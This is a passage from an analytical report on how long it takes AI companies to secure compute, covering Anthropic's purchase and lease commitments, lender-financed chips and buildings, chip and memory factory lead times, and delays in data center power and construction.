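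Very little of that future revenue is under contract. By the end of June, customers had committed to $10.8 billion, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion due in the first year. The $10.8 billion is the company's remaining performance obligations, which are sales that customers have agreed to but that it has not yet recorded as revenue. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), so the figure is a poor forecast of sales.

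### Why the published totals differ

Within three weeks of the prospectus, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they included different items.

| Total | Source | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Herrera and Kahn, October 26 | Cloud purchases |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | $417 billion of contracts, probably leases, plus Google chips for 2028–2031 |
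| Up to $750 billion | Herrera and Kahn, October 26 | Cloud purchases, one large chip lease and the Google chips for 2028–2031 |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | The same, eight days later |

Herrera and Kahn attributed $389.9 billion of their $475 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That equals the October minimums for the first three plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda account for the rest of the $475 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding the top of that range and a five-year chip lease of $125.2 billion to the $475 billion gives about $750 billion.

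It is less clear what the $417 billion covers. Forlini wrote that Anthropic signed these contracts on December 31, 2025, which can't be right if they include the Google and Amazon deals, because those date from March and April 2026. She also wrote that the contracts start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, which sounds more like leases than cloud purchases, the largest of which last seven to ten years. The $475 billion and the $417 billion add up to $892 billion, close to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported a week later for purchases and leases together, so they are probably two parts of the same total. The $125.2 billion lease would then be part of the $417 billion, and the $750 billion would leave out most of the leases.

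Anthropic leaves the Google chips for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations because the payments depend on how much capacity arrives and on other conditions. If the whole purchase goes ahead, Anthropic's commitments exceed $1 trillion.

The September draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion in agreements with six partners, but Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. The draft described about 80% of the total as impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. The minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and the Broadcom leases made up 80% of the total in that draft. The largest remaining item was the SpaceX agreement.

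By mid-November, Anthropic had $441.7 billion in commitments it couldn't cancel and another $218 billion that were partly cancelable, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). The $441.7 billion is about half of the $900.9 billion, but the true share is probably higher because AIStockWire counted only $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts. Some contracts are hard for outsiders to find. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found one worth about $11.6 billion in the filings of Akamai, a cloud company that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name.

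### How lenders paid for the chips

Epoch AI's August 2026 case study traces how other people's money paid for most of Anthropic's $50 billion American building program. The chips cost the most, at $34.5 billion:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created only for this transaction, used the lease to borrow from investors. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the group, which included Blackstone and several global banks.
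3. The lenders release the money as each of the roughly 16 batches of racks arrives, a little over $2 billion at a time on average.
4. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and rents them to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

Lenders had little history to judge Anthropic by, so Broadcom provided a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying for the compute. Broadcom lends none of the $34.5 billion. After a default, it could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, then cover what the protected lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

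Broadcom's backstop covers $30 billion of the debt. Of that, $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and $24 billion pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion has no backstop and pays 8.5%. Epoch AI points out that the 2.75-point gap overstates the value of the backstop, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

Even at the full 2.75 points, the backstop saves only about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at around 6% takes roughly $8.2 billion a year, so the saving is about 8% of the rent. The backstop probably matters more for how much investors were willing to lend. They lent $4.5 billion without it and $30 billion with it, though nobody knows how much they would have lent if Broadcom had refused.

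In a much larger deal on October 26, 2026, banks and Blackstone committed $63 billion to buy more chips for Anthropic through another new company, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026). Broadcom again backs the part of the debt that is repaid first, this time by supporting the equipment's resale value.

### How lenders paid for the buildings

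Five project companies, one for each site, borrowed the $15.2 billion for the 1.43 gigawatts of buildings. Fluidstack, which operates data centers for AI developers, leases the buildings, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. The loans average $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of everything except computing hardware at $12 billion per gigawatt, so lenders appear to be covering most of the construction. The loans range from under $8 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to over $13 billion at River Bend and Meridian Arc.

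Google backstops Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt project developed by TeraWulf. If Fluidstack misses rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or pay to end the lease, with that payment going toward the project's $3.2 billion of debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The debt still carries 7.75% interest, and no comparable loan without the backstop exists, so the backstop's effect on the rate is unknown.

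The rate may be high partly because Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, which it has committed to do. Their risk is therefore highest during construction, which makes up most of the delay.

Fluidstack owes ten years of rent on the buildings, with options to extend, while Anthropic's chip lease ends after five. Someone will have to fill the buildings with new chips or find another tenant well before the first ten years are up.

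Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at leading AI companies. The argument is fairly persuasive for the near term, since investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and the $63 billion deal suggests that their willingness to invest has grown. It is less persuasive at several times the scale. Both backstops come from companies that profit when Anthropic installs more of these chips, and Broadcom's commitments grow with each deal. Lenders might also be less generous to a company with ordinary growth.

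### What borrowing does to the delay

Borrowing let Anthropic order computing capacity based on revenue it expected but did not yet have. The chip and building loans came to $49.7 billion, more than five times its annualized revenue when it announced the program in November 2025. If lenders had refused to lend more than the company's annualized revenue, Anthropic would have had to wait about seven months, until about June 2026, to borrow that much. If revenue had tripled each year instead of growing even faster, the wait would have been about 19 months. Either wait would have delayed every later step by the same amount.

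The loans did not speed up the factories or the building crews. Investors committed much of the money in early 2026, yet about $10 billion of the chip money will probably still be unspent in summer 2027. The chips in the $63 billion deal will start arriving in 2027. Arranging a loan can even lengthen the delay, since the five project companies raised their debt before construction began. Anthropic and Fluidstack saved time mainly by working at once with several developers who brought permitted sites with access to power.

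The lenders release the chip money in stages, so part of an order can still change after the contracts are signed. The lenders have committed to the full $34.5 billion, so they probably couldn't refuse the next stage just because Anthropic had a bad quarter. But if racks failed to arrive or Anthropic stopped paying rent, they could presumably withhold any money they hadn't yet released. The developers borrowed their construction money up front, so a problem halfway through could leave finished buildings with too few chips.

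Some of Anthropic's other funding depends directly on revenue. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request through 2030, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, according to Zinner. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each of which requires Anthropic to reach a compute capacity milestone. A year of weak revenue could therefore reduce the money available for new orders while Anthropic still had to pay for old ones. A late data center could delay Amazon's next payment as well as the chips inside it.

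## Lead times for chips and chip factories

An AI company that has signed its contracts and raised its money still has to wait for chips. An order takes months if the factories have spare capacity. Otherwise, a chipmaker has to expand a factory or build a new one, which takes roughly two to five years.

Chip factories had little spare capacity in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), customers' forecasts implied that sales at Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would double the next year. The company expected to supply enough chips for only about 70% growth. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia has since raised that figure to about 75%.

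### From blank wafer to server rack

Production starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon that each become many chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, takes roughly three to four months to build up the circuits on a wafer layer by layer. Meanwhile, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A stack typically takes about half a year to make. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC or a contractor then mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base, the substrate. Companies such as Foxconn assemble the packaged chips into server racks. Packaging and assembly each take several weeks.

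The processors and the memory can be in production at the same time, so

production time = the longer of (processor wafers, memory) + packaging + server assembly

With these typical durations, that comes to about eight months.

Buyers often wait less time than the chips take to make. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that tens of thousands of chips took about half a year to arrive, and Meta once waited six months for 10,000 chips of an older Nvidia model. Nvidia can deliver this quickly because it starts production before it has every order. At the end of July 2026 it held $32 billion of inventory, about four months' worth at that quarter's costs.

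Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, its newest generation of chips, in August 2026, and had earned $20 billion in revenue from it by October 25, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). On the same eight-month cycle, the factories must have started on those chips by about February. Large cloud companies had the new racks in use in about a month, half as long as the previous generation took.

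### The memory shortage

Memory was probably the scarcest part in 2026. Nvidia told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further. Nvidia also expected supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. The research firm TrendForce expects the memory shortage to last through 2028 (*NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge*, 2026).

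TrendForce also forecast that the average price of HBM would rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM, a common amount in the newest models, would then cost about $8,500 instead of $3,800. Some of the increase reflects a better product, since about half of shipments will be HBM4, a newer type that costs $3 to $5.50 per gigabit.

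A memory maker that switches wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives up three to four gigabits of ordinary memory for each gigabit of HBM it gains, so the shortage spreads to the ordinary memory used in phones, laptops and AI servers. Stacking lines also limit HBM output, and makers can't add them as quickly as they can raise prices.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total spending will grow by 50% in 2027. Spending on everything else, from processors to buildings, would then fall by about 9%. That is hard to believe when Nvidia expects 75% growth and all of its production costs, memory included, come to less than 30% of its sales. The 68% is probably too high, but even with a much lower share, a good part of the extra spending would buy the same memory at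 a higher price and add no compute.

Prices may also make memory look scarcer than processors when both are short. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh's August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that memory companies were raising prices very quickly and TSMC very slowly. If he is right, a shortage at TSMC makes customers wait but hardly changes what they pay.

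### Expanding a factory

One gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 memory wafers. Dwarkesh Patel quoted these figures from an earlier conversation with Dylan Patel and said they might have changed. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026 and 50 in 2027. If the extra 20 gigawatts were all Vera Rubin, factories would need to process 1.1 million more 3-nanometer wafers and 3.4 million more memory wafers than the year before.

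A factory that is already full needs more machines to process more wafers. The hardest to get are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the finest circuit patterns onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Epoch AI put the delivery time for ASML's equipment at 12 to 18 months in 2025. The factory then has to install the machines and adjust its process until most of the chips work, which brings the total to about two years.

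A new chip factory takes four to five years. Permits and preparation come first, and construction alone was expected to take around three years at TSMC's site in Arizona.

Suppliers of simpler parts take a similar time to expand. In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, to expand the capacity Kinsus reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus already has the campus and expects to start production in the second half of 2027, but the additional capacity is due only in the third quarter of 2028, about 21 months after the announcement.

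| What the order requires | Usual wait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Room in existing production | About half a year | Meta's 10,000 chips, six months |
| More capacity at an existing site | About two years | Kinsus substrates, about 21 months |
| A new factory for advanced chips | Four to five years | TSMC Arizona, about three years for construction alone |

Anthropic's revenue jumped in the spring of 2026. If a chip company had responded immediately, existing factories could have delivered the chips around the end of the year. Chips from newly ordered machines would arrive in 2028, and chips from a new factory in 2030 or 2031. Epoch AI concludes more generally that the delay grows with the size of the order.

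The half-year wait also depends on the factories having spare capacity. When they are full, the industry as a whole can't get more chips that quickly, and a buyer who gets chips in six months has either reserved them earlier or taken a place that another buyer wanted.

### How far ahead Nvidia orders

Nvidia deals with these delays by committing to its suppliers years in advance. Its supply commitments, which cover components and manufacturing capacity, reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $50.3 billion a year earlier. Nvidia attributed the three-month increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, according to the Korean news article *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026).

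Dividing the commitments by Nvidia's cost of goods sold gives a rough idea of how far ahead it has ordered. The costs below are calculated from Nvidia's reported revenue and margins.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Production cost that quarter | Months of production covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 10 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 35 |
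| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 40 |

Nvidia will use up the commitments sooner than that if its sales keep growing. Revenue for the fiscal year that ends in January 2027 should be about $425 billion. If revenue then grows 75% and margins match Nvidia's forecast, the following year's production would cost around $205 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion in commitments would last nearly two years.

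Higher prices account for some of the increase in commitments, but probably not most of it. Even if the price of every component had already risen by the 122% that TrendForce expects for HBM in 2027, Nvidia would still have ordered about three and a half times as much as a year earlier.

Some of these commitments end later than the customers' own orders. Amazon's latest order, for 2 million chips, runs until July 2028, while Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. OpenAI's commitments through 2030, together with its plans, come to about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, and at that rate 12 gigawatts would bring in $480 billion.

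But Nvidia is helping to pay for some of this demand. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and guarantees part of the financing for other developers' data centers. In August, it expected these developers to provide about a quarter of its business the next year. Shilov put Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. If a developer whose financing Nvidia guarantees ran into financial trouble, Nvidia could lose money on the guarantee and have to find another buyer for the chips.

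Nvidia has already lost money on advance orders. In early 2025 the US government began to require export licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations. Writing off a tenth of its current purchase commitments would cost $39 billion, half its operating profit in the latest quarter.

Ordering too little in advance is costly as well. Nvidia had agreed prices with some customers before memory became expensive, and it can't easily charge them more. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. On $130 billion of expected revenue, that would reduce gross profit by about $4.4 billion.

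Google and Broadcom, which develop Google's AI chips together, have the same production times but less need to guess future demand. Google uses many of the chips itself, so it can base orders on its own plans and use any that outside customers don't take. Broadcom designs chips for a small number of very large buyers. Anthropic's agreement to buy capacity on Google's chips for 2028 to 2031 also gives both companies years of notice.

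### Mirrors for lithography machines

Nvidia orders directly from TSMC, the memory makers and the packaging companies. TSMC and the memory makers then decide how many machines to order from ASML, which orders mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. ASML's EUV machines need extremely precise mirrors to direct their light, and Zeiss takes a long time to make more of these mirrors.

Dylan Patel compared this chain to a whip, because a movement at the handle takes a while to reach the tip. He said that earlier in 2026, people at Zeiss didn't think they would need to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. By August they had accepted that number. He thinks demand for AI justifies more machines, but he still expects roughly 100 in 2030.

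Each company in the chain has reasons to expand less than its customers ask. Suppliers know that in a shortage, buyers may order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. A machine or factory also has to keep earning for many years after current orders are filled to recover its cost. Memory makers had a glut as recently as 2023.

If each supplier in a chain plans for a little less growth than its customer forecasts, the shortfalls compound. Suppose AI companies expect demand for chips to grow 100% a year, and each of four suppliers in turn (the chip designer, the chip factory, ASML and Zeiss) plans for 80% of the growth its customer forecasts. The designer then plans for 80% growth a year, the factory for 64%, ASML for 51% and Zeiss for 41%. If demand grows as the AI companies expected, it will quadruple in two years, while Zeiss's mirror production will only double.

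Higher prices at every stage could correct this, but prices don't rise evenly. Dylan Patel said that anyone with $400 million who could persuade ASML to sell them an EUV machine should buy one, wait, and resell it for more than $1 billion. If that is even roughly true, the machines are worth far more to chip makers than ASML charges, and ASML and Zeiss earn too little from the shortage to have much reason to rush.

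### Dwarkesh Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel found it hard to believe that mirrors could hold up an industry with so much money to gain. He estimated that $6 billion spent on factories and their equipment buys the capacity to make one gigawatt of chips every year. Suppose each gigawatt brings in $100 billion of AI revenue a year. Over five years, the first gigawatt earns for five years, the second for four, and so on:

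(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

Even after he assigned half of this revenue to everyone else involved, more than $100 remained for each dollar spent on the factory. He argued that someone would surely find a way to make more mirrors.

The figure of $100 billion per gigawatt is optimistic for now. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 billion per gigawatt, which would halve the total to $750 billion. The five gigawatts also need data centers, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $44 billion per gigawatt, or $220 billion in total. Subtracting that leaves about $530 billion, still a very large return on $6 billion.

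Dylan Patel agreed that the money would eventually lead suppliers to expand. He said that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would make a difference, but the same would have to happen at every company in the supply chain. He didn't expect that in 2026, 2027 or 2028, because capital is scarce. He expected AI developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while the industry's capital spending would be about $2 trillion.

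Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter, almost three times what Zeiss would need in his example, so scarce capital doesn't explain why nobody has paid for more mirrors. His point about the rest of the supply chain is stronger. Extra mirrors are useless if the memory makers don't expand too, so whoever pays for them is betting that many other companies will also invest.

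Nvidia has begun to pay for expansion at some of its suppliers. In October 2026 it announced billion-dollar deals with six of them for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with the added supply due from 2027 through 2028 (Uko 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). These are mostly late stages of production, where new capacity raises output fairly soon. Dwarkesh Patel may well be right that profits of this size will reach the mirror makers too, but that would make little difference before 2029. Even if Zeiss could double its mirror output immediately, ASML would still have to build the machines and chip makers would have to install them.

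### How fast chip supply is growing

Supply has grown quickly despite these lead times. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Part of the increase came from selling more equipment per gigawatt, since Nvidia says it can earn $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion for the previous generation. At those rates, the quarter's sales equal about 4 gigawatts, compared with 2 a year earlier.

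Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029, so annual growth in the additions would slow from 67% to about 35%. His 2026 figure is at least twice the 10 to 15 gigawatts that Amodei gave in February, but his 2029 figure is only about a third of the 300 gigawatts that Amodei's yearly tripling would produce. These figures don't account for efficiency gains. Dylan Patel estimates that the chips going into data centers in 2026 have three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation.

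## Lead times for power and data centers

The chips Nvidia sold in its latest quarter can draw about 4 gigawatts. To house and power them, developers need land, permits, a building, cooling equipment, transformers to lower the voltage, and either a grid connection or an on-site power plant. Crews then install and test the racks. Electricity usually takes the longest to get, and developers call this wait the "time to power."

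Developing a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis. A developer can announce a data center without having the land, a definite source of power, or the permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard a project as past its riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of the three.

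Many developers also request grid connections they may never use. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, mostly for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute 311 gigawatts of data center demand in Texas to phantom projects. Texas now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative requests have begun to slow.

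### Grid connections and transformers

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, collects waiting times from the International Energy Agency, local reporting and industry analysts. The table combines them with what the turbine makers told investors in the summer of 2026.

| What the site needs | Reported wait |
|---|---|
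| Grid connection, United States | 1–3 years on average, up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| Grid connection, United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Grid connection, Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Grid connection, Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Large transformer, North America | More than 2 years on average, up to 5 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 years or more |
| On-site power of any kind, United States | 1–2 years |

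A utility has to study how a large new customer would affect the grid, and it may then need new lines or power plants. New plants also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. In 2024, US generation projects waited a median of 30 months for that approval and another 35 months to start operating.

Before the pandemic, a large transformer took about a year to arrive. Manufacturers build each one to order, and one late part can delay the whole unit. Suppliers now quote three to five years for one part, a bushing for the device that adjusts the transformer's voltage. New factories take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced one in September 2025 that should open in 2028, and Siemens plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

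Large cloud companies reduce this delay by ordering transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, so the equipment is made during permitting and construction. Suppliers also reserve production slots for buyers who pay in advance, which means companies with less cash wait longer.

### Power plants on the site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own electricity, usually from natural gas, but large turbines take almost as long to get as a grid connection. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts.

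On-site power saves time mainly when the developer uses smaller turbines or engines, or already has a place in the queue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it can allow a data center to start operating a year or more sooner. The Colossus site in Memphis uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses turbines for part of its first phase. Meta plans 400 megawatts of its own generation in Ohio.

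In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled gas plants that run without a grid connection. In their model, a plant of 10 to 20 megawatts produced electricity for 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for grid electricity in Houston. Larger plants came much closer to grid prices. The owner of an off-grid plant also needs spare turbines or batteries to cover breakdowns and maintenance, while the utility provides most of this backup for grid customers.

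Gas plants also need air permits and a pipeline, which can take longer to get than a grid connection. The developers of a data center campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned to start operating at the end of 2026 with two gas plants. They applied for permits to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from each plant, because higher emissions trigger a stricter review. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision until July.

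Oracle dropped the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also run on gas, and the only planned pipeline had to cross state land. New Mexico had refused permission for the crossing in March, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that its customer would receive the site in the first half of 2027.

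Latitude Media reported that 3% of the large data centers due in 2026 planned to use only on-site generation. Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that sites that would generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of projects but nearly half of all announced capacity. The largest sites are therefore the most likely to plan on-site generation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but poorly for several gigawatts, so some of these plans may be too optimistic.

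### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's researchers date the start of a data center project from the first land clearing in satellite images or from local permits. They usually estimate the start of operations by adding the 150 days described earlier to the date the roof is complete. They also estimate when the whole site reaches one gigawatt by measuring its chillers and cooling towers, since nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat.

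These dates are approximate. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, but sharp ones are sporadic, and clouds can hide the site. Depending on fan speed, the cooling equipment could remove between half and twice as much heat as the model estimates, although Epoch AI's estimates were very close at the two sites where it knew the true capacity. By the time a new permit or image shows that a site has passed one gigawatt, the site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts.

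Among the sites it had tracked by November 2025, Epoch AI found that going from the start of construction to one gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years, including projected dates. It forecast that five sites would reach one gigawatt in 2026:

- Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle in January
- xAI's Colossus 2 in February
- Microsoft's Fayetteville in March
- Meta's Prometheus in May
- OpenAI's Abilene in July

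Abilene received its first chips in June 2025, so the forecast allowed about 13 months to go from the first chips to a gigawatt.

The assumed 150 days can hide differences between builders. If one company fits out its halls in 90 days, Epoch AI's estimate will be two months too late unless another document gives the true date. The method can also date a building too early. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded from rooftop chillers at the cloud company Nebius's New Jersey site that the first 25 megawatts had arrived in about October 2025. But when SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, later flew a thermal camera over what seems to be the same building, the installed cooling equipment was cold, which showed that the building was not yet running.

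The developer of that building planned to deliver 50 megawatts in four months using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very fast, but late suppliers and the cooling and electrical work stretched the project to 10 or 11 months, which is still quick for the industry.

### The 122 days of Colossus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, says it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days in 2024. People often cite this as evidence that data centers don't need to take years to build. The other projects below took much longer, but the start and end points used to measure them differ.

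| Project | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Converting an existing building | 122 days |
| Nebius, New Jersey | A new 50-megawatt building | 10–11 months |
| Colossus 2 | Start of construction to one gigawatt, as xAI projected | 12 months |
| OpenAI, Abilene | First phase, 147 megawatts | 13 months |
| Typical large US project | Approval to first operation | 24 months |

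xAI started with an existing industrial building and brought in gas turbines. It therefore skipped most of the construction and much of the wait for the grid, which left mainly the delivery and installation of equipment. Measured against the 150 days that Epoch AI allows for that stage alone, Colossus was about a month faster than usual, an impressive result but much less so than 4 months against 24.

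The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies between company announcements and the activity visible in satellite images. The 122-day figure may therefore depend on what xAI counted as the start and finish. Other developers can use the same method only where they find a suitable empty building with enough power nearby.

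Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical US project takes 24 months, averaging across sites that wait for a grid connection and sites that start on temporary turbines. Their estimates for other countries are 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude both the early search for land and permits and the time a 100-megawatt site needs to reach full capacity, which is about a year.

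Data center construction is getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covered 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that the median construction time had fallen by five months. Large sites took no longer than small ones, partly because builders now repeat standard designs and use prefabricated power and cooling modules. Meta installed chips in climate-controlled tents while the permanent buildings were being built. Faster construction shortens the total delay only if the electricity is ready too, so power probably now determines the opening date at more sites than before.

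### How often schedules slip

In March 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, reported that companies planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of large data centers that year. About 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 had only been announced. The firm concluded that 30–50% of the planned capacity would probably not open by the end of 2026.

Sightline gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months, so a site with no construction under way in March should open in March 2027 at the earliest. All 11 gigawatts, or about 70% of the total, would then be late. To forecast fewer delays, the firm must have expected some sites to be further along than they looked or to be built unusually fast.

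Even if half the capacity due in 2026 slips, 8 gigawatts would open that year, about a third more than the nearly 6 gigawatts Sightline counted for 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that Sightline had missed much of the construction and counted many projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. They found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed over the previous six months by about 1% for sites that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

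Their first criticism looks right. SynMax estimates that about 11 gigawatts opened in the United States in 2025, nearly twice Sightline's figure for the whole world. The investment bank Jefferies put the 2025 total at 8.9 gigawatts, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. Sightline counts only sites above 50 megawatts announced since 2024, which explains part of the difference. Its data may also be out of date, because the version that Patrizio covered in July, under the name of the firm Currence, still showed 5 gigawatts under construction.

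However, the stable SemiAnalysis forecast doesn't show that companies are keeping to their schedules, because a forecaster who expected a site to open a year late doesn't have to change the forecast when it does. According to The Register, Jefferies, whose count is larger than Sightline's, also found that only half of the US capacity due in 2026 was under construction (12 of 24 gigawatts).

SynMax compares construction progress with companies' announced dates. In April it estimated that about 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 risked being more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which summarized a Financial Times report. Many of these sites could still open before the end of the year. A building due in March that opens in August is five months late but doesn't change the annual total,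 so SynMax's estimate is compatible with a steady forecast for December.

Oracle is developing a ten-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The plan was to deliver 1.4 gigawatts in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, only one of which had signs of a building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. The images also showed only one building under construction at a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County.

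The companies denied any delays. OpenAI said its program was on schedule and would accelerate, Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy said the Milam County site was on pace to be one of the fastest ever delivered. Construction executives reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

Both sides could be telling the truth if the companies have changed their target dates. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* notes that companies often announce a date years ahead and then quietly move it, so SynMax now records both the original and current dates. It also publishes estimates for individual buildings. In April, the site of one building due in June 2026 was still only cleared land, and SynMax expected the building to be finished in December 2027. It expected another, due at the end of 2027, to be finished more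 than seven months early.

Totals for 2026 will not be available until the year ends, but some of the largest sites have opened. By November, New Carlisle had passed the one gigawatt that Epoch AI had forecast for January. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity by then than any other AI data center, according to Epoch AI. These projects have the most money and attention behind them, so they may not be typical.

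More of the delay may appear in 2027. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) found in June that several projects due over the next few quarters were ahead of public expectations, but that companies had postponed about 4.5 gigawatts until late 2027. By June 2024, developers had cleared the land for half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025, but by June 2026 they had not done so for many of those due in the last quarter of 2027. Faster construction could make up some of the lost time.

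SynMax, Sightline and SemiAnalysis all sell construction data, so each gains from showing that public information is unreliable. They disagree mostly about which announcements to believe. A forecast of running compute should probably start with sites that have power and permits, then allow for delays of several months at a large minority of those sites.

### Why speed is worth more than cheap power

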